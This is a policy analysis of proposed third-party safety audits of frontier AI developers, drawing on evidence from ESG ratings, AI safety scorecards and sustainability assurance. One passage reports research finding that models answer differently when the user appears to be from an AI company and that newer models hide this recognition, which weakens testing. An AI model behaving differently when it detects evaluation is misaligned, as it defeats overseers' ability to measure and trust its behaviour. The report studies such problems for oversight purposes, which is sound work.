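A report could be worth its cost even if it taught the public almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues would give the public a summary but send the full text to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. A director who reads that the safety team has no power to delay a launch can act on that. A developer that expects an outside review may also invest in safeguards earlier.

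How strong that discipline is depends on the chance of being caught and on what happens next. Suppose that skipping a safety test would save a developer $20 million by allowing an earlier launch. If the developer cares only about money, it will run the test when

chance that the audit reveals the omission × cost to the developer if it does > $20 million

With a 10% chance of discovery, the cost would have to exceed $200 million. The maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million, so the fine alone would not be enough even if discovery were certain. The rest would have to come from customers who leave, insurers who raise prices or directors who dismiss the managers responsible. Real managers also care about obeying the law and their reputations, so this calculation overstates the difficulty. But customers and insurers can punish only what they hear about. The argument from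 discipline therefore also depends on informative reports, although it may be enough for a few well-placed people to read them.

A second benefit is the record that an audit leaves. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. For example, an auditor might report in 2028 that a developer's monitoring of its models is faulty. If the developer didn't fix it and a model did serious damage in 2029, the report would help an attorney general prove what the company knew and when, even if the finding were redacted from the public copy.

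The same record can also protect the company in court. Brundage and colleagues list this among the benefits to developers, because a clean audit helps to show that a company took reasonable care. A lenient audit could therefore do harm by giving a careless developer a defence.

Somebody also has to act on the evidence. Khan describes audits and disclosure as a detection layer, which constrains nobody unless its findings have consequences. The Illinois sponsors amended their bill to clarify that it creates no civil liability, so most enforcement falls to one state office. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told the Washington Examiner that the federal draft would be "just words on paper" without government staff to pursue cases.

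Lawmakers are another possible audience. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an evidence dilemma in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act early on AI and may leave people exposed if they wait. California's transparency law is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. On that reasoning, if an auditor reported that half of a developer's promises were too vague to check, legislators could see which clause of the law to tighten, even though customers would learn nothing about the developer's models.

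The last hope is that weak audits will create a profession capable of strong ones. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights expects the Illinois law to spur the development of expertise and standards across the country. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, asked in Schweikert's report whether such laws will lead to something stronger or lock in a modest baseline. That baseline could persist because auditors who spend their first five years checking signatures will have built their methods, prices and staff around that task.

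### Letting the government test and judge

Khan asks why private auditors should do this work at all. The US government uses outside assessors in its FedRAMP programme because there are too many assessments for officials to do themselves. There are only about five frontier developers, so officials could assess each one directly. Khan thinks this might be quicker than creating a private auditing profession. It would also end the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own assessor, and keep the work close to the classified information that only the government holds.

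The two developers that backed the Illinois audits also want governments involved in testing, though on different terms. OpenAI proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when the agency was most overloaded.

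Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency is no longer enough. He says it was the right policy while nobody knew what form the dangers would take, but the dangers are now clear enough to regulate AI as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block or reverse a release. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

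*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), focuses on the criterion used in audits. Under its proposal, a regulator would set minimum safety standards that could never fall below a level already reached, so a company could no longer make its audit easier by promising less.

Brundage and colleagues answer that most governments struggle to hire and retain enough experts and to keep pace with the industry. They also don't want one institution to control all AI oversight. They would have private auditors do the work while public bodies set minimum requirements and punish negligence. Khan accepts part of this. A credible government tester would have to recruit from the companies it tests, which brings its own conflicts of interest, and an early draft of the federal bill implied funding of only about $100 million a year.

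Khan's argument about numbers seems right for now because there are so few developers, though Khan allows that a mixture of public and private assessors may make sense as the number of models grows. But moving the work into government would solve only the problem of who pays. Officials would have no better way than private auditors to measure the risk that a model escapes control. They also couldn't learn from a pre-release test whether the company keeps its promises for the rest of the year.

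### The points on which the answer turns

Five questions of fact divide these people, and evidence from other industries bears on most of them.

If two competent auditors would reach different verdicts from the same files, the result depends on which auditor the developer hired. CCIA and TechNet expect this to happen. OpenAI proposes a common set of standards as the remedy. Khan points out that a single set of standards is also easier for the industry to shape. If the industry did shape it, auditors might agree with one another only because they were all checking things that don't matter.

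**Does checking find errors?** An auditor who has every document may still miss a fault. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, since it can't audit work that none of its members understand. Few firms could assemble such a team today.

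**Can companies leave out what matters?** Khan observes that under OpenAI's proposal a developer would write its own framework and report and decide what to redact, and that an audit would test compliance with the framework but not whether the report was complete. Khan proposes that the developer file an unredacted version with a regulator and that someone else settle disputes over redactions. Anthropic has made a narrower offer. In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would still be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

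**Are auditors free to report bad news?** Auditors may be reluctant to criticise a developer that pays them. Anthropic has proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to developers so that companies can't shop for a lenient one, according to The Decoder. Chiodo also worries that evaluators with a desk and a badge at the company will befriend staff at Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise them. Close contact with staff helps auditors find faults, but it also makes them more reluctant to report those faults.

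**Can anyone measure AI safety?** Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or progress towards AI that improves itself, although OpenAI puts both near the centre of its proposal. Whoever writes the tests will in effect decide what counts as dangerous, and the developers have much of the expertise and data.

Testing is also harder because models can respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. The differences were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that newer models no longer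 do this, so a tester is less likely to notice when it happens. Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being watched. Steinhardt replies that sampling random conversations doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems before they occur.

Reports may well reveal more about some risks than others. Penetration testers can try to steal a model's weights and report whether they succeeded, and an auditor can establish whether a promised test took place. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether a model would resist its developer's control. Reports could therefore become informative about security and whether developers keep their promises years before they provide reliable evidence about the dangers that most worry the people who asked for the reports.

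## Do independent raters agree? ESG ratings and AI safety scorecards

The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, so nobody can yet compare two auditors' verdicts on the same developer. The closest large body of evidence is ESG ratings, where several firms have scored the same companies for years. Different firms' scores are only moderately correlated. Three scorecards of AI developers agree more about which companies are ahead, but they cover few companies and share some of their evidence.

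### How far ESG raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six large raters: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. Its basic measure is the correlation, which is 1 when two raters' scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. In a 2020 draft of the paper, the correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 across 924 companies that all six had scored in 2014. Raters agreed most about environmental matters (0.53) and least about governance (0.30). The low agreement about governance is a concern for AI audits because the Illinois auditor has to assess internal controls.

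Raters differed even on facts that anyone could look up. The correlation was only 0.59 on whether a company's chair and chief executive are different people, which is a matter of public record. It was 0.30 for health and safety and 0.04 for taxes. On lobbying, Sustainalytics and Moody's tended to reach opposite conclusions. Agreement was much higher on whether a company had joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge, with a correlation of 0.92.

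Many investors only want to find the best companies or avoid the worst. A fifth of the sample is about 184 companies, but only 15 were in the top fifth for all six raters, and only 23 were in the bottom fifth for all six. That is still far more agreement than chance would produce. If the raters had ordered the companies at random, the expected number in either group would be 924 × 0.2⁶, or about 0.06. The raters agreed somewhat more often on the worst companies than on the best.

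### Three ways to disagree about one company

Two raters can disagree because they cover different topics (scope), judge the same topic by different evidence (measurement) or give the topics different importance (weight). Suppose rater A scores a mining company out of 100 on worker safety and water use, with each counting for half the overall score. Rater A gives 80 for safety, because the company has a thorough safety policy, and 60 for water. Rater B differs in all three ways.

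| Step from rater A to rater B | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A's score | 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 | 70 |
| Measurement: B counts injuries instead of reading the policy, and gives 40 for safety | 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 60 | 50 |
| Weight: B counts safety as three quarters | 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 | 45 |
| Scope: B adds lobbying, scores it 20 and counts it as a fifth of the total | 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 20 | 40 |

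Measurement accounts for 20 of the 30 points between the raters, and weight and scope account for five each. But this split depends on the order in which the differences are introduced. If the weights had changed first, while safety still scored 80, the total would have risen from 70 to 75, and the new measure of safety would then have lowered the total by 30 points.

Real raters are harder to compare, because each picks its own indicators. Berg and colleagues sorted 709 indicators into 65 categories, such as water, taxes and product safety, and averaged each rater's indicators within each category. They then estimated the weight each rater gave each category. These estimates reproduced between 79% and 99% of the variation in the raters' overall scores, so grouping the indicators lost little information. To deal with the problem of order, the draft estimates one set of weights for each pair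 of raters and applies it to both raters' category scores. The resulting gap is the measurement part. Topics that only one rater covers make up the scope part, and the remainder is weight.

For Barrick Gold, a mining company, Refinitiv's score was 1.6 standard deviations above KLD's. Differences in measurement accounted for 0.77 standard deviations of that gap, differences in weight for 0.42 and differences in scope for 0.41. The two raters' different assessments of pay at the company accounted for about a third of the 1.6 gap.

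Across all six raters, the published paper attributes 56% of the disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight. The small share for weight seems solid, but the split between measurement and scope depends on how broad the categories are. If one rater judged "supply chain" by child labour and another by carbon emissions, this method would count the difference as measurement. If the categories were so narrow that each held only identical indicators, the raters would share no categories and all the disagreement would count as scope. One calculation in the draft gave scope and measurement roughly equal shares.

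Berg and colleagues also found what they call a rater effect, in which a company that did well with a rater in one category tended to do well with the same rater in the others. In the draft, this effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores, while differences between companies explained 22%. This may be because rating agencies usually assign analysts to companies rather than topics, so an analyst's general impression of a company may carry over from one topic to the next. An audit team that works with a single developer could have the same problem.

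The Illinois law would probably prevent some of these disagreements. It fixes most of the scope by listing ten topics that a framework must cover, and weights hardly matter because the auditor gives no overall score. But the law does not say what evidence would show that a developer had "substantially complied", so two auditors could still disagree over measurement, the largest source of disagreement among ESG raters.

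### More information can mean more disagreement

Auditors will see far more than ESG raters do, but the extra information may not bring their verdicts closer together. *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) found that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. Disagreement also rose after governments made disclosure mandatory, so the explanation can't just be that companies that are hard to rate choose to publish more. The raters disagreed more about outcomes than about policies, and disclosure increased disagreement about outcomes more.

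Raters without data may agree because they fill the gap with similar assumptions, and start to differ once they have data to interpret. If so, two auditors who both report that a developer has a testing policy may agree only because neither has looked at the tests. Disagreement between two auditors who have examined the results could be more useful to readers, if both explain their reasoning.

Raters also sometimes change old scores. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, compared different downloads of Refinitiv's historical ratings and found widespread changes. Higher ESG scores were associated with better stock market performance in the rewritten data but not in the original data. Anyone who tested Refinitiv's record with the later download would have credited it with predictions it had not made. Auditors' reports should be easier to test in this respect if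 the public copies stay as first published.

### What the raters get right

A score can be noisy and still contain information. *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) treats each rating as a mix of a company's true ESG performance and the rater's errors. The researchers used up to seven other ratings to predict one rater's score, then kept only the predicted part. If the raters' errors are unrelated, the other ratings can't predict them, so what remains is mostly signal. When they used this part instead of the original score, the relationship with stock returns more than doubled in size and became statistically significant. They estimate that noise makes up over 60% of a rating.

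Those two results fit together. In a simple model with purely random errors:

measured relationship = true relationship × share of the score's variation that is signal

With 60% noise, the measured relationship is only 40% of the true one, so removing the noise should multiply it by 2.5.

This method removes only the errors that raters don't share. Most raters read the same company reports, and a company with a large reporting department might impress all of them. What their ratings have in common would then reflect skill at reporting as well as good conduct. Stock returns can't separate the two, because investors may also reward good reporting.

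Serafeim and Yoon (2022) ran a better test in *Stock Price Reactions to ESG News* by checking whether the average rating predicted later news about a company's ESG conduct, such as a scandal or an improvement. It did, but less well for companies on which the raters disagreed. This is fairly strong evidence that ratings carry some information about conduct, although companies that receive a lot of press coverage also produce more news to predict. The finding also gives readers reason to trust a rating more when other raters independently reach the same one.

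*The Signal in the Noise* argues against forcing raters to use one method. A standard method would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate, and raters would have less reason to improve it. It could also hide a value judgement, because people disagree about how much, say, water pollution matters compared with discrimination. Since most raters in effect use a weighted average, a company can offset worse treatment of one group of workers with better treatment of another. Berg, Jay and colleagues would instead standardise what companies disclose, so that raters argue about interpretation rather than facts. Even for carbon emissions, about 80% of the figures that Trucost, a major data provider, supplied for companies' own emissions and purchased energy were estimates that filled gaps in reporting.

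The European Union has taken a similar approach. Its regulation on ESG ratings, which has applied since July 2026, requires rating providers to seek authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority, which then supervises them. Providers must disclose their methods, manage conflicts of interest and reveal the weights if they combine environmental, social and governance scores into one. But the regulation doesn't prescribe what they measure, and it bars officials from interfering with their methods or results. The disclosures should make it easier for readers to work out why two ratings differ, but there is no reason to expect the ratings to converge quickly.

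### Why credit raters agree

Credit ratings show that independent raters can agree almost perfectly. Berg and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.99 between agencies, using older data and converting letter grades into numbers. A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to default, and everybody can see whether the borrower does. An agency can look back at all the companies it graded B, count how many defaulted and correct its method. ESG raters have no equivalent event to check their ratings against, and have to decide for themselves what good performance means. Credit raters also work from financial accounts, whose standards have converged over a century.

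Raters can agree and still be wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the main credit rating agencies, paid by the issuers, gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. People discovered the error because those failures were visible.

AI safety has incidents, but it has no event that, like default on a debt, is both clearly defined and common enough to count. Two auditors who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe therefore have no similar record to bring their estimates closer.

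### Three scorecards for AI developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the broadest scope. The institute gathers public evidence and survey answers from companies on 37 indicators, grouped into six domains:

- risk assessment;
- current harms;
- safety frameworks;
- existential safety;
- governance and accountability;
- information sharing.

Seven outside experts then grade the companies, each in the domains they know best, and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute averages their grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades with equal weight. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

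SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates only frontier AI frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". But the criteria test whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works or the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually gives test results, although xAI had promised in its framework to share such results.

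In AI Lab Watch (2025), one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, scored seven companies on what they were doing about extreme risks. The categories include preventing misuse, securing models against the most capable attackers and preparing for models that deceive their developers. The site describes its scores and weights as "largely judgment calls". In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), Stein-Perlman admitted that the numbers did not feel great but thought they were much better than nothing. A reader asked what a score of 37% would mean, a question that could be answered for a credit grade by giving a default rate.

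Stelling and colleagues briefly compared their results with the other two scorecards and noted that only theirs put Meta above Google DeepMind. The fuller comparison below covers the five developers that appear in all three scorecards, ranked only against each other.

| Developer | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, winter 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
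|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (34%) | 1st (27%) | 1st (C+) | 1st (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2nd (33%) | 3rd (17%) | 2nd (C+) | 2nd (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 4th (20%) | 2nd (21%) | 3rd (C) | 3rd (C) |
| Meta | 3rd (21%) | 4th (5%) | 5th (D) | 4th (D+) |
| xAI | 5th (16%) | 5th (3%) | 4th (D) | 5th (F) |

A rank correlation summarises how closely two orderings match:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

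Here n is the number of companies. SaferAI and the winter 2025 index differ by two places on Meta and one place each on Google DeepMind and xAI, so the squared differences add up to 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36 ÷ 120, or 0.70. The correlation is also 0.70 between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, and it is 0.80 between AI Lab Watch and the winter index. All three rank Anthropic first, and none ranks Meta or xAI in the top two.

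That looks better than the 0.54 for ESG ratings, but the comparison is weak. The ESG figure compares scores for 924 companies, while this one compares ranks for only five. Two raters who ordered five companies at random would reach 0.70 or higher about 12% of the time. Small changes also move the correlations a lot. SaferAI separates Meta from Google DeepMind by one percentage point, and swapping those two would raise both of its correlations to 0.90. Using the July 2026 index instead of the winter one would also raise both of the institute's correlations to 0.90. The dates of the ratings don't match exactly either, although SaferAI ranked the five developers in the same order in July 2025 as it did later.

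The raters are also less independent than they appear. The Future of Life Institute took both its indicators for safety frameworks and the underlying evidence from SaferAI. It also used AI Lab Watch's record of safety research. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, before ranking it third of 12. Agreement between raters is weaker confirmation when they share evidence, though none of this shows that any score is wrong.

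### Why the scorecards differ

Category weights explain little of the difference in AI Lab Watch's ranking. If its seven categories counted equally, instead of by Stein-Perlman's weights, the top three would stay in the same order and the only change would be a tie between Meta and xAI.

Differences in what the raters cover matter more. About 85% of Meta's score on AI Lab Watch comes from one category, support for safety research, which SaferAI doesn't count at all. Without that category, xAI would move above Meta, and Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI would shrink from nearly four points to about one. SaferAI also ranks Meta higher, but because Meta's framework describes specific ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe and makes more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Stelling and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the other raters mainly to this focus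 on written commitments.

Differences in measurement also contribute, because two scorecards can use almost the same heading for different things. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch gave xAI 28% for sharing information about risks and Google DeepMind 13%. A year later, the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a B- for information sharing and xAI a D. Either company may have changed, but the institute's domain also covers whether a company signed various voluntary commitments, endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is shown to be safe, and answered the institute's own survey. A company could do well on several of these without revealing anything about its models.

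The raters differ most in how strict they are. SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework 34%, while the institute's experts, using SaferAI's indicators, gave Anthropic a B- for safety frameworks in 2026. Anthropic had revised its framework in between, but the standards differ too, because SaferAI compares developers with industries that have managed deadly risks for decades. A reader would get much the same idea from both raters of which developer has the better framework, but quite different impressions of whether the framework is good enough. An audit that has to conclude whether a developer "substantially complied" depends on the second kind of judgement, because the auditor has to decide how much compliance is enough.

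Scope probably explains most of the differences in ranking between these scorecards, and measurement probably explains most of the differences in level. Berg and colleagues could estimate the percentage due to each cause, but five companies are too few to do that here. The Future of Life Institute has better data, since several experts grade the same company from the same evidence, but it keeps their individual grades confidential. Publishing them, anonymously if necessary, would show how far qualified people disagree when the scope and evidence are the same. This would be closer than any data now public to a comparison of two auditors with the same files.

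Changes in AI safety scores over time need the same caution as the rewritten ESG scores. *Towards quantitative AI risk management* describes SaferAI's first method, which used a scale from 0 to 5 and left out internal governance. SaferAI later switched to percentages, added governance and stopped counting documents other than the framework, so a developer's score could change even if its conduct did not. Scores may also depend on who collects the evidence. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores how much developers disclose. Mistral prepared its own report for the index in 2024, but the index's team had to prepare the 2025 report. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, the largest drop among the companies that the index lists by name. Mistral may have become more secretive, or the team may have missed evidence that Mistral would have known where to find.

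Serafeim and Yoon's test would be the natural next step for these scorecards, but there are too few developers and too few known incidents to run it. A crude version would also mislead, because it could miss failures that a developer never looked for or never reported. A developer with an F may have had such failures, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the developers involved in the hacking failures of 2026, disclosed theirs. Those three all ranked in the top four of that July's index, so high grades might appear to go with more danger.

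## How thoroughly sustainability reports are checked

ESG raters rely heavily on figures that companies publish about themselves, so an error in a company's report can pass straight into its score. Most large companies now hire an outsider to check at least part of their sustainability report. These checks are probably the closest existing practice to the audits Illinois will require. They seem to catch errors, but most checks are light, and many cover only part of the report.

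### What the checker does

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes ISSA 5000, the international standard for checking sustainability reports. Unless a law sets the terms, the company and its assurance provider, often an accounting firm, agree beforehand on what the provider will check and how thoroughly. At either level of thoroughness, the provider starts by learning how the company collects its data and where errors are likely.

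According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), a provider giving limited assurance assesses the risk of error for each disclosure as a whole, such as total carbon emissions, and chooses tests in response. The provider can stop if the tests turn up nothing suspicious. Otherwise, it must keep investigating until it can conclude that the information is either probably sound or materially wrong. The standard sets no minimum number of tests.

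Under reasonable assurance, the provider breaks each disclosure into separate claims, such as that the emissions total includes every factory and covers the right year. It tests those claims, revises its view of the risks if the evidence conflicts with it, and continues until the risk of a wrong conclusion is acceptably low. Some risk remains because the provider tests samples and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

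The guide gives an example of what a sceptical provider might do. A company's managers say that emissions fell because a lockdown cut production. But the company makes tinned and dried food, which people might buy more of in a lockdown, so the provider checks the sales records and finds that sales rose. It then asks how the company sold more while making less. A provider that only interviewed the managers could have accepted their explanation.

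The two levels of assurance lead to different conclusions. In a sample limited assurance report from the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), the provider writes that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the company's report is not fairly presented. Under reasonable assurance, the provider gives an opinion that the information is "fairly presented", in all material respects. A provider who had barely looked could truthfully write the limited conclusion, so its value depends on how thoroughly the provider searched for problems.

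### Which errors count, and against what standard

Both conclusions cover only material errors, meaning those that "could reasonably be expected to influence decisions" by readers. For figures, the provider sets a threshold in advance. The CFA Institute (2024), an association of investment professionals, explains that the provider can sign off without mentioning the errors it found if they add up to less than the threshold, and that it might not publish the threshold. If a company reports a million tonnes of emissions and the threshold is 5%, or 50,000 tonnes, errors adding up to 40,000 tonnes could stay in the report undisclosed.

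A percentage threshold would work badly for AI safety. A developer that skips one of 200 promised tests has missed only 0.5% of them, but the skipped test might have been the one that checks whether the model helps people make biological weapons. The auditor would have to consider what the skipped test could have revealed.

Auditors may also accept a criterion that the company wrote. ISSA 5000 works with "any suitable reporting framework", according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025), and some frameworks leave companies to develop their own criteria, according to the implementation guide. This is reasonable where no official measure exists. If a company publishes its own definition of a "near miss" at a factory and keeps to it, readers can at least compare its figures from year to year.

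But the provider must not accept whatever the company proposes. The guide describes a mining company that reports its progress on the UN's development goals but leaves out the goals on poverty, hunger and life below water. The provider has to decide whether those omissions are appropriate, and might not question the last one if it doesn't know that mining can contaminate water. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) counts omitted information as a possible misstatement. An AI auditor working in the same way would question danger thresholds set too high to matter, though the Illinois law doesn't expressly require auditors to do this.

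### How many companies get checked

The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and two other accounting bodies survey about 1,400 of the largest companies in 22 jurisdictions. IFAC's *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026) gives results for 2024, and Morrison's *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve* (2026) adds the American figures.

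| Sustainability reporting in 2024 | All 22 jurisdictions | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that reported something | 97% | 95% |
| Companies that obtained assurance on at least part of it | 75% | 88% |
| Share of assurance that was limited | 83% | 99% |
| Share of assurance from audit firms | 59% | 32% |

American companies are more likely than average to have some of their sustainability information checked, but the check is almost never done at the deeper level. They publish the checked information an average of 124 days after their financial audit reports. A similar delay would matter more for an AI developer, which may have released a new model in the meantime.

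Assurance of "at least part" of a report can cover very little of it. In an earlier survey of countries outside the G20, IFAC's *The State of Play* (2024) found that 97% of companies with assurance had their greenhouse gas figures checked, but only 51% had all four surveyed categories of information checked. A company could therefore advertise an independently assured report even if nobody had checked what it wrote about its workers.

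The World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), a business association, found a similar depth of checking in a separate set of reports. In its *Reporting Matters* (2025), 83% of reports had limited assurance, 1% had reasonable assurance and 16% had a mixture of the two. Companies attributed this to cost, lack of time and difficulty collecting data.

These figures are relevant to the hope that modest AI audits will grow into demanding ones. Morrison reports that the share of large companies with some assurance rose from 51% in 2019 to 75% in 2024, and NTIA notes that ESG auditing became more standardised as governments and investors demanded better reports. But the checks companies usually get are still light.

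### The rules in 2026

ISSA 5000 applies to reporting periods that start on or after 15 December 2026, wherever national bodies adopt it. ACCA's *Intro to proposed ISSA 5000* predicts that 2027 will be the first reporting year affected for most companies. Because the standard covers both limited and reasonable assurance, adopting it should make checks more consistent but not necessarily more thorough.

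The European Union has dropped its plan for deeper checks. The European Commission was to adopt standards for reasonable assurance by October 2028, after assessing whether they were feasible for auditors and companies. Legislators removed that requirement in February 2026 to avoid raising companies' costs, according to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026). The Commission now has until July 2027 to adopt standards for limited assurance, nine months later than planned. The directive also restricts mandatory reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover.

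California still intends to require reasonable assurance eventually. Its climate disclosure law, SB 253, applies to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state. The first reports were due on 10 November 2026 and needed no outside check, according to ALL4's *California SB 253 July 2026 Rulemaking Updates and Public Workshop* (2026). Fenwick's *CARB Previews 2027 SB 253 Reporting Rules and Confirms Delayed 2026 Deadline* (2026) describes proposals to require limited assurance from 2027 on emissions from companies' own operations (Scope 1) and from the energy they buy (Scope 2). Ramboll's *Regulatory roundup* (2026) gives 2030 as the year for reasonable assurance, but the current rulemaking does not cover that step, according to BDO's *California Rulemakers Provide Updates on Senate Bills (SB) 253 & 261*.

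The law may not survive that long. On 9 November a federal appeals court held that California could probably require Scope 1 and 2 figures but probably not Scope 3, which covers emissions by suppliers, customers and others. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) warns that a lower court could strike down the whole law if it finds that the Scope 3 duty can't be separated from the rest.

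The judges treated a company's own emissions as a fact about its operations. They were much more critical of a companion law on climate-related financial risk, which they said forces companies to publish "subjective ideological assessments". Opponents of AI reporting laws may make the same argument. A developer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is closer to a contested opinion than to a fact about its operations, such as whether it ran a test. The court did not consider AI, and its ruling is only preliminary.

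### Does checking make reports more accurate?

Researchers can't count errors that nobody has found, so several have counted restatements, in which a company revises figures from an earlier report. A restatement looks like evidence of poor reporting, but it also takes somebody to find the error and a company willing to admit it:

errors corrected = errors made × share found and admitted

Suppose one company makes 10 errors and corrects six, while another makes 20 and corrects two. A reader who takes fewer corrections as a sign of reliability will trust the second company more, even though it has 18 uncorrected errors and the first has four.

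Brian Ballou and three co-authors studied 2,339 reports from 42 countries in 2018 and summarised the results in *Sustainability assurance's link to reporting quality* (Journal of Accountancy, 2019). The odds that a company corrected an error were 1.87 times as high if it had assurance. This result came from assurance by accounting firms. Assurance by other providers had no clear link with error correction, but it did prompt companies to update their methods and definitions. Givaudan, a Swiss maker of flavours and fragrances, corrected its 2014 figures for energy, carbon dioxide and waste, and credited EY's assurance work with finding the mistakes. Following the GRI reporting standard did not help companies find errors.

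The 1.87 ratio concerns a rare event, since only about 12% of the 472 restated reports, or about 57, involved pure error corrections. Leaving aside the study's statistical controls, the ratio would mean that about 3.5% of assured reports had such a correction, against 1.9% of the others. Companies that volunteer for a check may also be more willing to admit mistakes. Two of the four researchers hold professorships named after EY and Deloitte, which sell this service. But in data from 32 countries, Bentley‐Goode, Simnett and colleagues also found more restatements where the checker was an accounting firm (*Choice of assurance provider and impact on quality of sustainability reporting*).

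Errors in sustainability reports can be large. *Restatement of CSR Reports* (Pinnuck, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) found restatements in more than a third of the reports it examined, which were by the world's 250 largest companies from 2006 to 2013. For comparison, 3.1% of America's 1,000 largest companies restated their financial accounts in 2010. The median change to a restated sustainability figure was 9.6%, well above the 5% that another research team treated as material. About half the restatements corrected errors, and the rest reflected new methods.

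The errors tended to make companies look better than they were, mainly in figures about social performance. Companies with audited reports were more likely to correct such overstatements. Pinnuck and colleagues think most of the bias came from weak information systems rather than deliberate deception. Nearly half the companies restated at least four times in the period, so one round of checking evidently didn't fix the problem. If an outsider had approved the original figures, a later correction shows that the first check missed something.

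*Carbon Accounting Quality* compares reported emissions with the level a statistical model predicts, so it doesn't rely only on restatements. Companies with assurance reported better figures, especially when the assurance was more thorough, but only for the types of emissions the provider had checked. If the only reason for the difference were that careful companies tend to buy assurance, their unchecked figures should have been better too. This is fairly good evidence that the checking itself helps, although a company might also take more care over figures it knows somebody will check.

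More thorough checking can make a company look worse. Berg, Oliver and Rigobon (2024), in *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting*, found that companies with assurance reported 9.5% more carbon, relative to their size, than their peers, but later cut their own figure by 3.3%. Part of the gap may exist because companies that emit more are more likely to buy assurance, but part is probably because unchecked companies leave emissions out. An investor who compared the published figures would then penalise the company that had counted properly. An AI developer with a thorough auditor could look worse than its rivals for the same reason.

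More accurate figures don't necessarily mean better conduct. Tan found in *Assuring Sustainability* that, among companies with a high environmental impact, assurance was associated with lower carbon emissions and fewer violations of environmental rules afterwards. The finding on violations is more convincing, because a company can't remove violations by changing its accounting. So a polluting company's choice to be checked is informative. In Illinois, every large AI developer will have to hire an auditor, so readers will learn nothing from the hiring itself and will have to rely on what the auditor writes.

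### What readers think the auditor did

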